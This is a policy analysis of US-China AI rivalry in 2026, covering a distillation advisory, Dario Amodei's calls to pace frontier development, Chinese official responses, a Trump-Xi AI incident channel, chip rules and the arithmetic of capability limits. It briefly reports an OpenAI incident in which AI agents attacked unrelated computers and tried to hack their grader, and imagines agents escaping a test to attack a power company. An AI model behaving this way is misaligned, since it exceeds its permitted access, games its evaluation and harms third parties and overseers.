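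Unofficial commentators connected the dispute to the AI talks, which the two governments now planned for Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, predicted that the talks would produce a few "toothless" clauses on managing risk. According to Asia Times's summary, Chen thought the United States wanted global AI rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. *Global Times* argued that Washington no longer expected to knock China out of the competition and was trying to prolong its advantage. Both commentaries described lock-in, but the ministry's statement did not make that charge against the talks.

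### The September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory lists the models each company used. Moonshot had distilled 18 of them, including Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies concluded that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies developed AI. They also said that DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it had obtained through distillation.

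The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports, but they did not accuse Beijing of directing them. They also acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected to what they called its malicious use on an industrial scale.

China rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China's AI was the result of technological self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that she did not address any of the charges against particular companies. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the charges a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

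The American case is strongest on how the companies got access. Opening thousands of accounts under false pretences is different from studying a competitor's product or distilling a Chinese model that its developer has published for anyone to use. Copying also raises a safety concern, because American developers train their models to refuse some dangerous requests, and a company that copies the abilities can leave out the refusals. And if the chip controls are legitimate, Washington has good reason to stop Chinese companies from benefiting from restricted chips through the models Americans trained on them.

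China can reply that distillation is not clearly illegal. A customer who breaks a company's terms of service normally faces a closed account or a lawsuit, not government sanctions. American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers whose work they used for training without permission, so their objection to others training on their models' answers looks selective. Much of the evidence also comes from companies that compete with the accused. And Chinese engineers have made real advances in efficiency. Asia Times describes designs that use only the relevant parts of a model for each question, which a company cannot learn just by collecting another model's answers.

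Large-scale copying probably took place, since several American companies reported it separately and Beijing has not answered the specific charges. It is much less certain that copying was the core of Chinese AI development. Sanctions that cut a company off from customers, chips or cloud services would deprive it of the benefit of its own research as well as of whatever it had copied, so they would help preserve the American lead even if every charge in the advisory were true.

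## September to December 2026: the calls to slow AI development

On 12 September 2026, four days after the American advisory on distillation, the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked machines.

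### A slowdown with a condition

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, but he now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators almost the same access as an employee to work inside it, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He wanted them to start voluntarily because laws take time, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian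 ones "to the extent this is possible".

According to Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei argued that those projects would take risks that American companies were carefully avoiding. Even if nothing went wrong, he wrote, the projects would then be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

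Amodei therefore wanted to "keep democracies’ AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Jake Sullivan had used almost the same words in 2022, shortly before the first chip controls. Amodei asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on chip smuggling and to stop companies in authoritarian countries from distilling American models without permission, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports. His company, Anthropic, had taken these positions before and had already warned of a future in which authoritarian governments set the rules for AI with the help of American compute.

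Suppose the best American models are eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Under Amodei's condition, American companies could slow down by eight months in total before China caught up. If stricter controls widened the gap to a year, the companies could slow down by a year. In his plan, the controls provide time for safety work. But they would affect Chinese companies immediately, and China would have a say in the limits only if the third step succeeded.

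If American companies use their lead over China to take more time on safety, the lead shrinks, so Amodei was not simply proposing to preserve it. But he also promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead, which is possible only if the controls slow Chinese developers at least as much as American developers slow themselves.

### What he offered China

The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible coordination with China from Amodei's essay. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and the highest is a full pause, which Amodei thought unlikely. He also wanted a global standards body but admitted that giving it real power would be hard.

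His model for the speed limit was the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure from outside how fast a company's AI is improving itself, whereas a satellite can count missiles. A data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests partly because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. On the same principle, the two governments could begin with AI rules whose violation would be visible, which would exclude a speed limit.

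Embedded evaluators might solve this problem, since they would see a company's training from the inside. But China would have to admit them to DeepSeek or Moonshot, and the United States would have to let China rely on what evaluators found at Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese negotiators resisted intrusive inspection during the test-ban talks, and China would probably resist embedded evaluators too.

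The same column says the essay is unbalanced, with three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing. It cites a mathematical model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk. In one version of the model, the leading country pauses and the trailing country sprints to overtake it. According to the column, the sprint ends when the trailing country comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when its chip supply is cut. If that is right, evidence about accidents would do more to slow China than export controls. A model with two players and a few variables cannot settle the matter, but it does show a weakness in Amodei's plan, which relies mostly on export controls.

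Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei never explains which kind of lead matters, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories or drones. He also warns that a very large American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough. This is speculative, but it is a risk of widening the lead that Amodei's reasoning leaves out.

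### The foreign ministry's answer

On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned fearmongering and said all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

It is unclear what Guo considered fearmongering. Xinhua presented his remarks as a response to company heads who wanted to slow AI down, which would mean he was dismissing warnings about the technology. But Mint reported that the question he was answering also concerned Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, so he may have been objecting only to fear of China. The second interpretation seems more likely, because Chinese regulators published their own warning about AI on the same day.

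In the remarks that Xinhua and other outlets reported, Guo also left out most of the objections usually attributed to China. He did not accuse the United States of seeking hegemony or a monopoly, mention chip controls, or say that a slowdown would lock in the American lead. He also did not reject a slowdown in principle or say on what terms China might join one. The commerce ministry had accused Washington of seeking a monopoly days earlier, but it was responding to the distillation advisory. Combining the two statements makes the government's reply to Amodei sound harsher than it was.

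Guo's silence does not mean that his ministry welcomed the essay. Xi was due in Washington ten days later, so the ministry had good reason to avoid a quarrel over the opinions of a private citizen whom Trump was also criticising.

### The newspapers and the scholars

*Global Times* made the full accusation in an editorial on 13 September, the day before Guo spoke. According to Mint, it said that Amodei's true agenda was to curb China's AI through technological barriers, uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from global AI governance. The paper had good evidence for the claim about barriers, since Amodei openly asked for chip controls and measures against distillation. It was wrong about exclusion, at least for his final step, because he wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation.

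The editorial also argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control". *Global Times* thus accepted one of the dangers Amodei described and used it to argue for giving China a larger role.

*China Daily* followed on 14 September, calling the statements by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to the Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. *China Daily* argued that Americans had failed to stop Chinese companies by restricting chips and equipment and were now turning to software.

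The charge of coordination is weak. Altman and Musk endorsed the essay after it appeared, and they and Amodei run competing companies. TechRadar describes Altman's relationship with Amodei as notoriously chilly. The three may have wanted protection from Chinese competitors, but they might also have agreed because their own models had begun to misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed such incidents.

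*China Daily* was more persuasive when it compared the plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. China made the same complaint about the missile export regime of 1987. Amodei wrote that governments need not take his steps strictly in order, so the plan allows early talks with China. But if American companies settle the standards among themselves first, China will be asked to accept ones it did not help to write. *China Daily* ended its editorial by recommending that the two countries cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it welcomed the planned talks on AI safety.

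Chinese scholars criticised Washington as well as the companies. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a *Global Times* news report, quotes Xin Qiang, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, as saying that governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". The lock-in argument has almost the same form as it did in 1963.

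But Xin mainly complained that American politicians were so afraid of China catching up that they were neglecting safety and long-term risks. Both criticisms can be fair, because one concerns limits that would bind China and the other concerns Washington's refusal to bind its own companies. Together, though, they mean Washington can be criticized whether or not it regulates AI. The United States would answer both if it accepted a set of rules first and then negotiated them with China.

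Ma Jihua, a Chinese technology analyst, told the newspaper that the United States would not be able to constrain China's progress. If Ma is right, Beijing has less to fear from American controls than its newspapers suggest. Chinese commentators often express both confidence and grievance, perhaps because confidence appeals to readers at home and grievance to readers in developing countries.

### Warnings from inside the Chinese government

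China's minister of state security published an essay on 13 September. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he listed six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the country's political regime. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (KPBS, 2026) adds that he accused "certain nations", clearly meaning the United States, of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

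The minister's essay made the accusation of containment and also treated AI as dangerous. But his list of dangers only partly matched Amodei's. Amodei worried most about AI escaping its developers' control, while a security minister in a one-party state also worries about AI weakening the party's control. The remedies for that second danger are censorship and surveillance, so the two men could both be alarmed about AI and still disagree about what to do.

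On 14 September, the Standardisation Administration of China, with guidance from the Cyberspace Administration, released an updated safety framework that came closer to Amodei's concern. The officials wrote that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" and that people needed to watch whether its speed and direction might exceed "human anticipation and control", according to The Straits Times. They also warned that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and easier to carry out on a large scale, Mint reports.

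An official framework takes months to prepare, so this one was not a reply to an essay published two days earlier. Its drafters had evidently come to the same worry separately, or by reading the same research. The framework is therefore good evidence that the Chinese state takes the danger seriously.

Chinese regulators agreed with Amodei about one of the dangers but did not propose his remedy. The officials asked for attention and vigilance, and the passages that reporters quoted set no limit on how fast a company may improve its models. These statements do not show that China would accept a slowdown. Mint notes that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for slower development either, and that the government treats AI as a source of economic growth and national power.

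### Trump's refusal

President Trump rejected the slowdown at least as firmly as Beijing did. On 14 September he called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS. In a phone call with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, he said that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He said people who warned about it were playing into the hands of those who did not want American AI to succeed, and "that could also be China".

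Chinese newspapers suspected Americans of using safety to stop China's progress, and Trump suspected critics of doing the same to America. They were reacting to different parts of the same essay. Trump focused on the slowdown by American companies, which alone would help China catch up, and the newspapers focused on the chip controls, which alone would hold China back.

Washington refused a slowdown and was also not carrying out all the measures against China that Amodei wanted. NDTV reports that Trump was open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, had not taken harsher steps against smuggling through Southeast Asia and had held off sanctioning Chinese companies accused of distillation. One reason was that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, metals that American arms makers need. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that American data centres also depend on many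 Chinese components.

Trump and Amodei, however, shared the goal of keeping China from catching up. House Speaker Mike Johnson also said that the United States must not lose its edge, and that Congress would not take the lead on AI safety. A Chinese official following the American debate that week would have seen leaders who disagreed on most things but agreed on the need to stay ahead of China.

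### The Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Beforehand, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for American Progress, urged the two governments to use their AI dialogue to discuss a slowdown. Economic officials meeting in New York discussed the more modest steps of sharing information on AI risks and giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

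Trump ruled out anything larger before Xi arrived. He wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement at the White House on 24 September that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control".

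Trump was partly right about China, which had not offered to slow its own companies. But "leave it exactly where it is" misdescribed China's position, because its government had just published a new safety framework and was building an international AI organisation in Shanghai.

The White House announced the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two results.

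The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains. Xinhua kept calling it artificial intelligence and did not mention the new term. This could mislead readers of later documents, because "super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses it for all AI. An American promise about "super intelligence incidents" would therefore cover today's AI too.

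Neither government's summary of the AI agreement mentions weapons. Xi's statement at the White House covered the development of all AI, so it was broader than the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, but he made it in a speech and the two countries did not adopt it as a joint rule. After the May summit, Trump had talked about possibly working with China on guardrails. In September he still favoured guardrails at home, but the agreement with China contained none, unless the incident channel counts as one.

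### What the incident channel could do

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in the meetings just before the summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

If, for example, agents in an American laboratory escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did, and broke into the computers of a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States and might retaliate. With a working channel between the two governments, American officials could quickly tell them it was an accident and describe how to stop the agents. Chinese officials could do the same after an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

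The channel suits both governments because it would bind them equally without slowing anyone's AI development. China would not have to accept inspectors or reveal how its best models work. In these respects, the channel resembles the agreement under which China and Russia notify each other of missile launches, and it is easier to accept than a limit on AI development.

Its value depends on details that the two governments had not announced. Berkowitz points out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Without an agreed list, each government would decide for itself after an accident, and it may prefer to hide one that would embarrass a leading company or reveal what its models can do. Chinese officials have an additional reason for caution, because Washington could use a report about a Chinese model to justify further controls.

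### The November chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

Washington tightened its chip controls before the next summit. Chinese companies could still rent advanced American chips in foreign data centres, a loophole that NDTV described in September as one of the harder ones to close. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires companies to have a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

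The rule could matter a great deal to Chinese developers. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign data centres. A company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to exaggerate the harm, and a licence requirement may not cut off access completely. But if the estimate was roughly right, the United States had found a way to slow a leading Chinese company without needing China's consent or slowing its own AI development.

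In September Amodei, the head of an American company, proposed a slowdown in the United States together with stricter controls on China. By late November the US government had adopted a stricter control but not the slowdown. It had been looking into the loophole since 2023, so it was not carrying out Amodei's plan. But the sequence still looks bad from Beijing, because it gave Chinese officials who expected Americans to restrain China more readily than themselves another example.

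American companies did face some new expectations at home. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. Such evaluators would make American companies easier to check but would not by themselves slow them down.

The rule took effect on the day that Xi received Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention AI, although China and the United States had created an AI dialogue eight weeks earlier. The White House had promised the next round of that dialogue by November, and Xinhua had said it would take place that month, so the Korea Times expected it to coincide with Trump's visit to Shenzhen. It is unclear whether the two governments held it. Experts could have met without publicity, and the declaration may have omitted AI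 because it also involved Russia, which was not a party to the AI agreement.

### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible American law with five elements:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- they would have to submit to testing and auditing;
- evaluators would work inside them;
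- a speed limit would prevent AI from taking over the whole work of improving AI;
- the pace of the most advanced development would be subject to control.

The speed limit would require a company that had trained a new frontier model to wait before using it to develop the next one. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic would voluntarily begin with 14 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

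A waiting period is easier to check than a rate of improvement, because an evaluator inside the company can record when a model was finished and when researchers first used it. This partly answers the objection to the speed limit in the September essay. A Chinese company's waiting period could not be checked this way unless China admitted evaluators too.

Anthropic's delay is evidence against the simplest form of the Chinese accusation, that Americans ask only others to slow down. The company delayed before any competitor, American or Chinese, had agreed to do the same. But the delay was only six weeks, and investors did not treat it as a serious setback. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement.

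Amodei's position on China changed little. He praised the White House for the incident channel and again supported coordination with Beijing on safety, but he wanted Washington to do this while "holding the line on export controls". He also repeated that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. *China Daily*'s main complaint about his first essay would also apply to the second. Some American supporters of a slowdown reason similarly. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has a large enough lead to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

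OpenAI made its own proposal the same day, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses it alongside Amodei's. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as a measure, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Models with lower perplexity are usually more capable.

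OpenAI was proposing a capability limit with a threshold and a way to measure it, neither of which China's white papers and AI initiatives have ever included. A common threshold would also raise a different question for China than Amodei's condition does, because stopping everyone at the same level does not in itself require the United States to stay ahead.

Beijing's view of the 30 November proposals is not yet clear. Chinese negotiators could not work out how to respond to them from Guo's September answer, because he did not discuss a threshold or the terms on which China might accept one.

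## Which limits would preserve an American lead

Beijing claims that limits on AI would stop China from catching up. This is true of only some limits, depending on their form and on whether China would catch up without them.

### The arithmetic of lock-in

Suppose a follower's best model matches the leader's best from 12 months ago, and the follower improves 1.5 times as fast. Each month the gap shrinks by half a month of the leader's progress, so the follower catches up in 24 months.

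If both halve their speed, the gap shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month, and the follower needs 48 months to catch up. It still catches up at the same level of capability, because the leader takes 48 months to make the progress it would have made in 24. If both must move at the same speed, or both must stop, the gap never closes, so these two limits fit the Chinese complaint best.

A fixed ceiling, by contrast, can help the follower catch up. Suppose that no model may go more than six months of progress beyond the leader's present level. The leader reaches the ceiling in six months and has to wait. The follower has 18 months of progress to make but needs only 12 months to make it, so it draws level in half the time it would have taken without an agreement.

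This changes if the follower is slower than the leader. At 0.8 times the leader's speed, it would never catch up on its own, and a freeze would stop the gap from growing.

| Limit | Follower 1.5 times as fast | Follower 0.8 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | Draws level in 24 months | Falls further behind |
| Both halve their speed | Draws level in 48 months | Falls behind half as quickly |
| Both move at one speed, or both stop | Stays 12 months behind | Stays 12 months behind |
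| Only the leader halves its speed | Draws level in 12 months | Draws level in 40 months |
| Ceiling six months above the leader | Draws level in 12 months | Draws level in 22.5 months |
| Ceiling six months below the leader, which keeps its models | Stays six months behind | Stays six months behind |

The same arithmetic applies to nuclear limits. Halving the American and Chinese arsenals, roughly 5,000 and 600 warheads, would leave their ratio unchanged, while a common ceiling of 600 would make the United States give up about 4,400 warheads and China none. Countries can dismantle warheads to meet a ceiling, but an AI ceiling below the leader's present level would be hard to impose because a company that deletes a model still knows how to train another.

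### What could overturn these results

The table assumes that both sides comply. If both agree to stop but the follower secretly continues at half its old speed, it catches up in 16 months. If instead the leader secretly continues at half its old speed, its lead grows from 12 months to 18 within a year.

Each side would also find different things hard to check. Americans can download and test many of the best Chinese models without permission, whereas Chinese testers would need permission to examine the best American models as closely. But outsiders learn a good deal about what happens inside American companies from lawsuits, evaluators and the press, and much less about what happens inside Chinese ones.

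A side with far more compute would keep an advantage even if both sides had equally good models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the compute of the top American companies at roughly 16 times that of the Chinese ones. If both reached a ceiling on model capability, the Americans could still run many more copies. The 1972 missile freeze similarly limited launchers but not the warheads on them.

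The leader may already have passed a ceiling by the time countries agree on it. American companies often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, so a ceiling set at the level of the best public model could already be below the level of their private ones. China would then be accepting the limit in the last row of the table while believing it had agreed to the one in the row above.

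### How far behind China is

Testers usually measure the gap by how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score, which is 12 months in the example. But the follower is improving faster and needs only eight months to reach the leader's present level, so "12 months behind" and "eight months behind" can describe the same gap.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. It used nine tests and described two of them as uncontaminated, meaning that their answers had not leaked into training data.

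Some measures make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) says that Stanford University's AI Index found the two countries' top models only 2.7 per cent apart. But the last few points on a test can take months to gain. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* found that models anyone can download, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were four to six months behind private models on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private tests.

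Converting a gap in index points into months requires a rate of progress. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of downloadable models since January at four months, or eight points on its index. At the average rate Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, 14 points a year, eight points would take almost seven months. American models had probably been improving faster than that average, so the same gap in ability represented less time.

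The gap also varies by skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish in July, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 on average reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of software attack in any of 41 tasks, while those American models did in 20.

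The latest figures for the American lead conflict. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the newer Kimi took 93 days to match a proprietary American model on one index but trailed the best ones by 11 to 12 points on another. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's average to allow for unreleased American models.

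Six to nine months is a fair summary of the gap, but its trend matters more for the objection than its size. A follower that stays about seven months behind is moving at about the leader's speed. If that continues, a common speed limit would take little from China, because China was not about to gain much ground. And if American progress is accelerating because AI helps to build AI, as Amodei believes, a limit on that process would hold the Americans back more. By contrast, a nuclear freeze would clearly restrict China more, because China is adding warheads and the United States is not.

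A Chinese planner could still object that the past few years are a poor guide, since China is building its own chip industry and may expect to speed up later. China would lose that chance under a permanent freeze but not under a short pause, although the compute gap could widen during the pause. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027.

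### Slowing only as far as the lead allows

Amodei's condition, that American companies slow down by no more than their lead, is designed to keep the United States ahead. ChinaTalk argues that the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than most people think, because the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy proven methods and buy training materials after the price has fallen. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the compute gap alone should put China about 13 months behind and that distillation recovers about half of that.

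The same estimate suggests that giving up half their compute would shorten American companies' lead by about three months. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. This assumes that capability rises steadily with each doubling, as it has in the past.

If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could slow down without an agreement with China and still keep its lead. That would allow more time for safety work, and it weakens the argument that only a race can keep America ahead. It also gives Beijing reason to expect that China would remain behind during an American slowdown.

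The main problem with the condition is that nobody has said how large the lead must be. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes putting this question to people in Washington who wanted tighter controls first and a slowdown afterwards. None had a clear answer. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that America was only six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. On that reasoning, the slowdown may never follow the controls. Amodei could answer this by saying how many months ahead American companies would need to be before they began to slow down.

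### A pause or a common speed limit

The Chinese objection applies most directly to a pause binding both countries. Supporters can reply that a pause would also keep the leader from pulling further ahead, and that more time for safety research benefits anyone an accident would harm. Bessent rejected the idea on 8 September 2026, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Nobody had made Beijing a formal offer that would show whether he was right.

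The Center for American Progress wanted Washington to find out. It argued that the two governments did not need to trust each other if both feared losing control of AI. It thought Beijing probably believed it could manage its own companies and worried more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. If so, China has a selfish reason to want American companies to slow down.

The think tank proposed an emergency channel, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down, a regular working group on pacing and a joint statement by the presidents. It also wanted both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control. It did not propose a rate of progress. The governments set up a channel and a dialogue later that month but announced nothing on pacing.

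None of these steps would preserve an American lead, and publishing control research would be useful to China. The think tank thought the United States should consider publishing some of it even if China did not, since Americans also benefit when Chinese models are safer. But some control research could also make models more capable, and deciding what to publish would then reopen the argument about the lead.

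The idea of defining a genuine threat came from the Chinese side. In a post before the talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked for a distinction between security threats and technological competition, and for proof that any rules would bind American companies equally. The Center for American Progress replied that Washington already restricted American models more than Chinese ones, since it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for weeks and exempted downloadable Chinese models from its review. This answer is good but incomplete. The framework for that review is secret, so China cannot check how it works, and the framework restricts the release of models rather than their development.

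### Agreed ceilings

China has least reason to call a capability limit lock-in if the limit is a ceiling set above both countries' best models and kept in place long enough for China to reach it. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a conditional ceiling, with restrictions that begin only once AI reaches a specified level of danger. Under this proposal, a network of safety institutes that includes China would judge whether a model was safe, and compute rules that applied equally to both countries would replace the American chip controls.

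*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) explains why an American might accept parity. It imagines a race in which the winner gets a fortune and the loser dies. A runner almost at the finish should keep running, but two runners side by side should agree to call off the race. Goldstein and Salib recommend a jointly run laboratory at the frontier, so that both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time.

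By the same reasoning, a country with a large lead should refuse a ceiling, and many Americans think their lead is large or could become so. In their view, the United States would spend money to reach the ceiling and then wait there while China caught up. The wait might be worthwhile if Americans used it to make models safer, but they would also have to trust China to stop when it reached the ceiling.

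OpenAI's version, in which the ceilings rise as companies demonstrate adequate safeguards, brings back some of the lock-in. A company with more compute and more safety researchers would probably qualify first for each increase. If Americans judged the safeguards, Chinese companies could have to wait for permission from their competitors' government.

Any ceiling also needs a way to measure capability. Kimi K3 was close to the best American models on some general tests and far behind them in hacking, so a limit on a general score could leave a dangerous skill unrestricted. Separate limits for hacking and biological weapons would target the dangers more directly, though the governments would have to agree on more tests.

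### Conduct rules

Rules on how AI is used have little effect on the gap between the two countries, because neither side has to slow its research. The country that is behind can accept the rule on human control of nuclear weapons and keep catching up. But such rules do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, which can arise inside a laboratory before anyone uses the model.

MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, goes further and proposes that American and Chinese models undergo the same tests before release, covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. A neutral body would write the standards, and websites that distribute models would have to check that downloadable ones had passed. The proposal meets China's demand for equal treatment and would give Chinese companies a way to sell in America that does not depend on a politician's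 opinion of them.

Reviewing models before release would not affect everyone equally. Nobody can recall a published model, so reviewers would have reason to be stricter with Chinese companies, which often publish theirs. Delays would also reduce copying. ChinaTalk calculates that if following American work is worth about six months to China, holding American models back for an extra six months could leave the gap much as it was. American companies could still use the unreleased models in their own research.

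Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the US-China dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. Sharing information about risks avoids the argument over whether limits would lock in an American lead, but it does not limit what either country develops.

### Mallaby's exchange

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, supported the chip controls in January 2023. He changed his mind after spending eight days in China in 2026. He had about 30 conversations about AI there, and people raised safety without prompting. He told The Wire China that the controls had slowed China a little but left it only six months behind.

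Mallaby proposes an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and Chinese governments would review models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and would stop companies from publishing the most powerful ones for download. Other countries would have to go along, he argues, because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. In return they would get access to AI, as NPT members get access to civilian nuclear power. To win China's agreement, Washington might loosen its chip controls, though Mallaby would not give them up in advance.

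More chips would narrow the American lead, so this design answers the Chinese objection better than any of the others. It would also lock in both countries' lead over everyone else, as the NPT did for the nuclear powers. Beijing would have to explain this to the developing countries to which it has promised equal rights and open models. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, so Beijing may have to explain a retreat from open models anyway.

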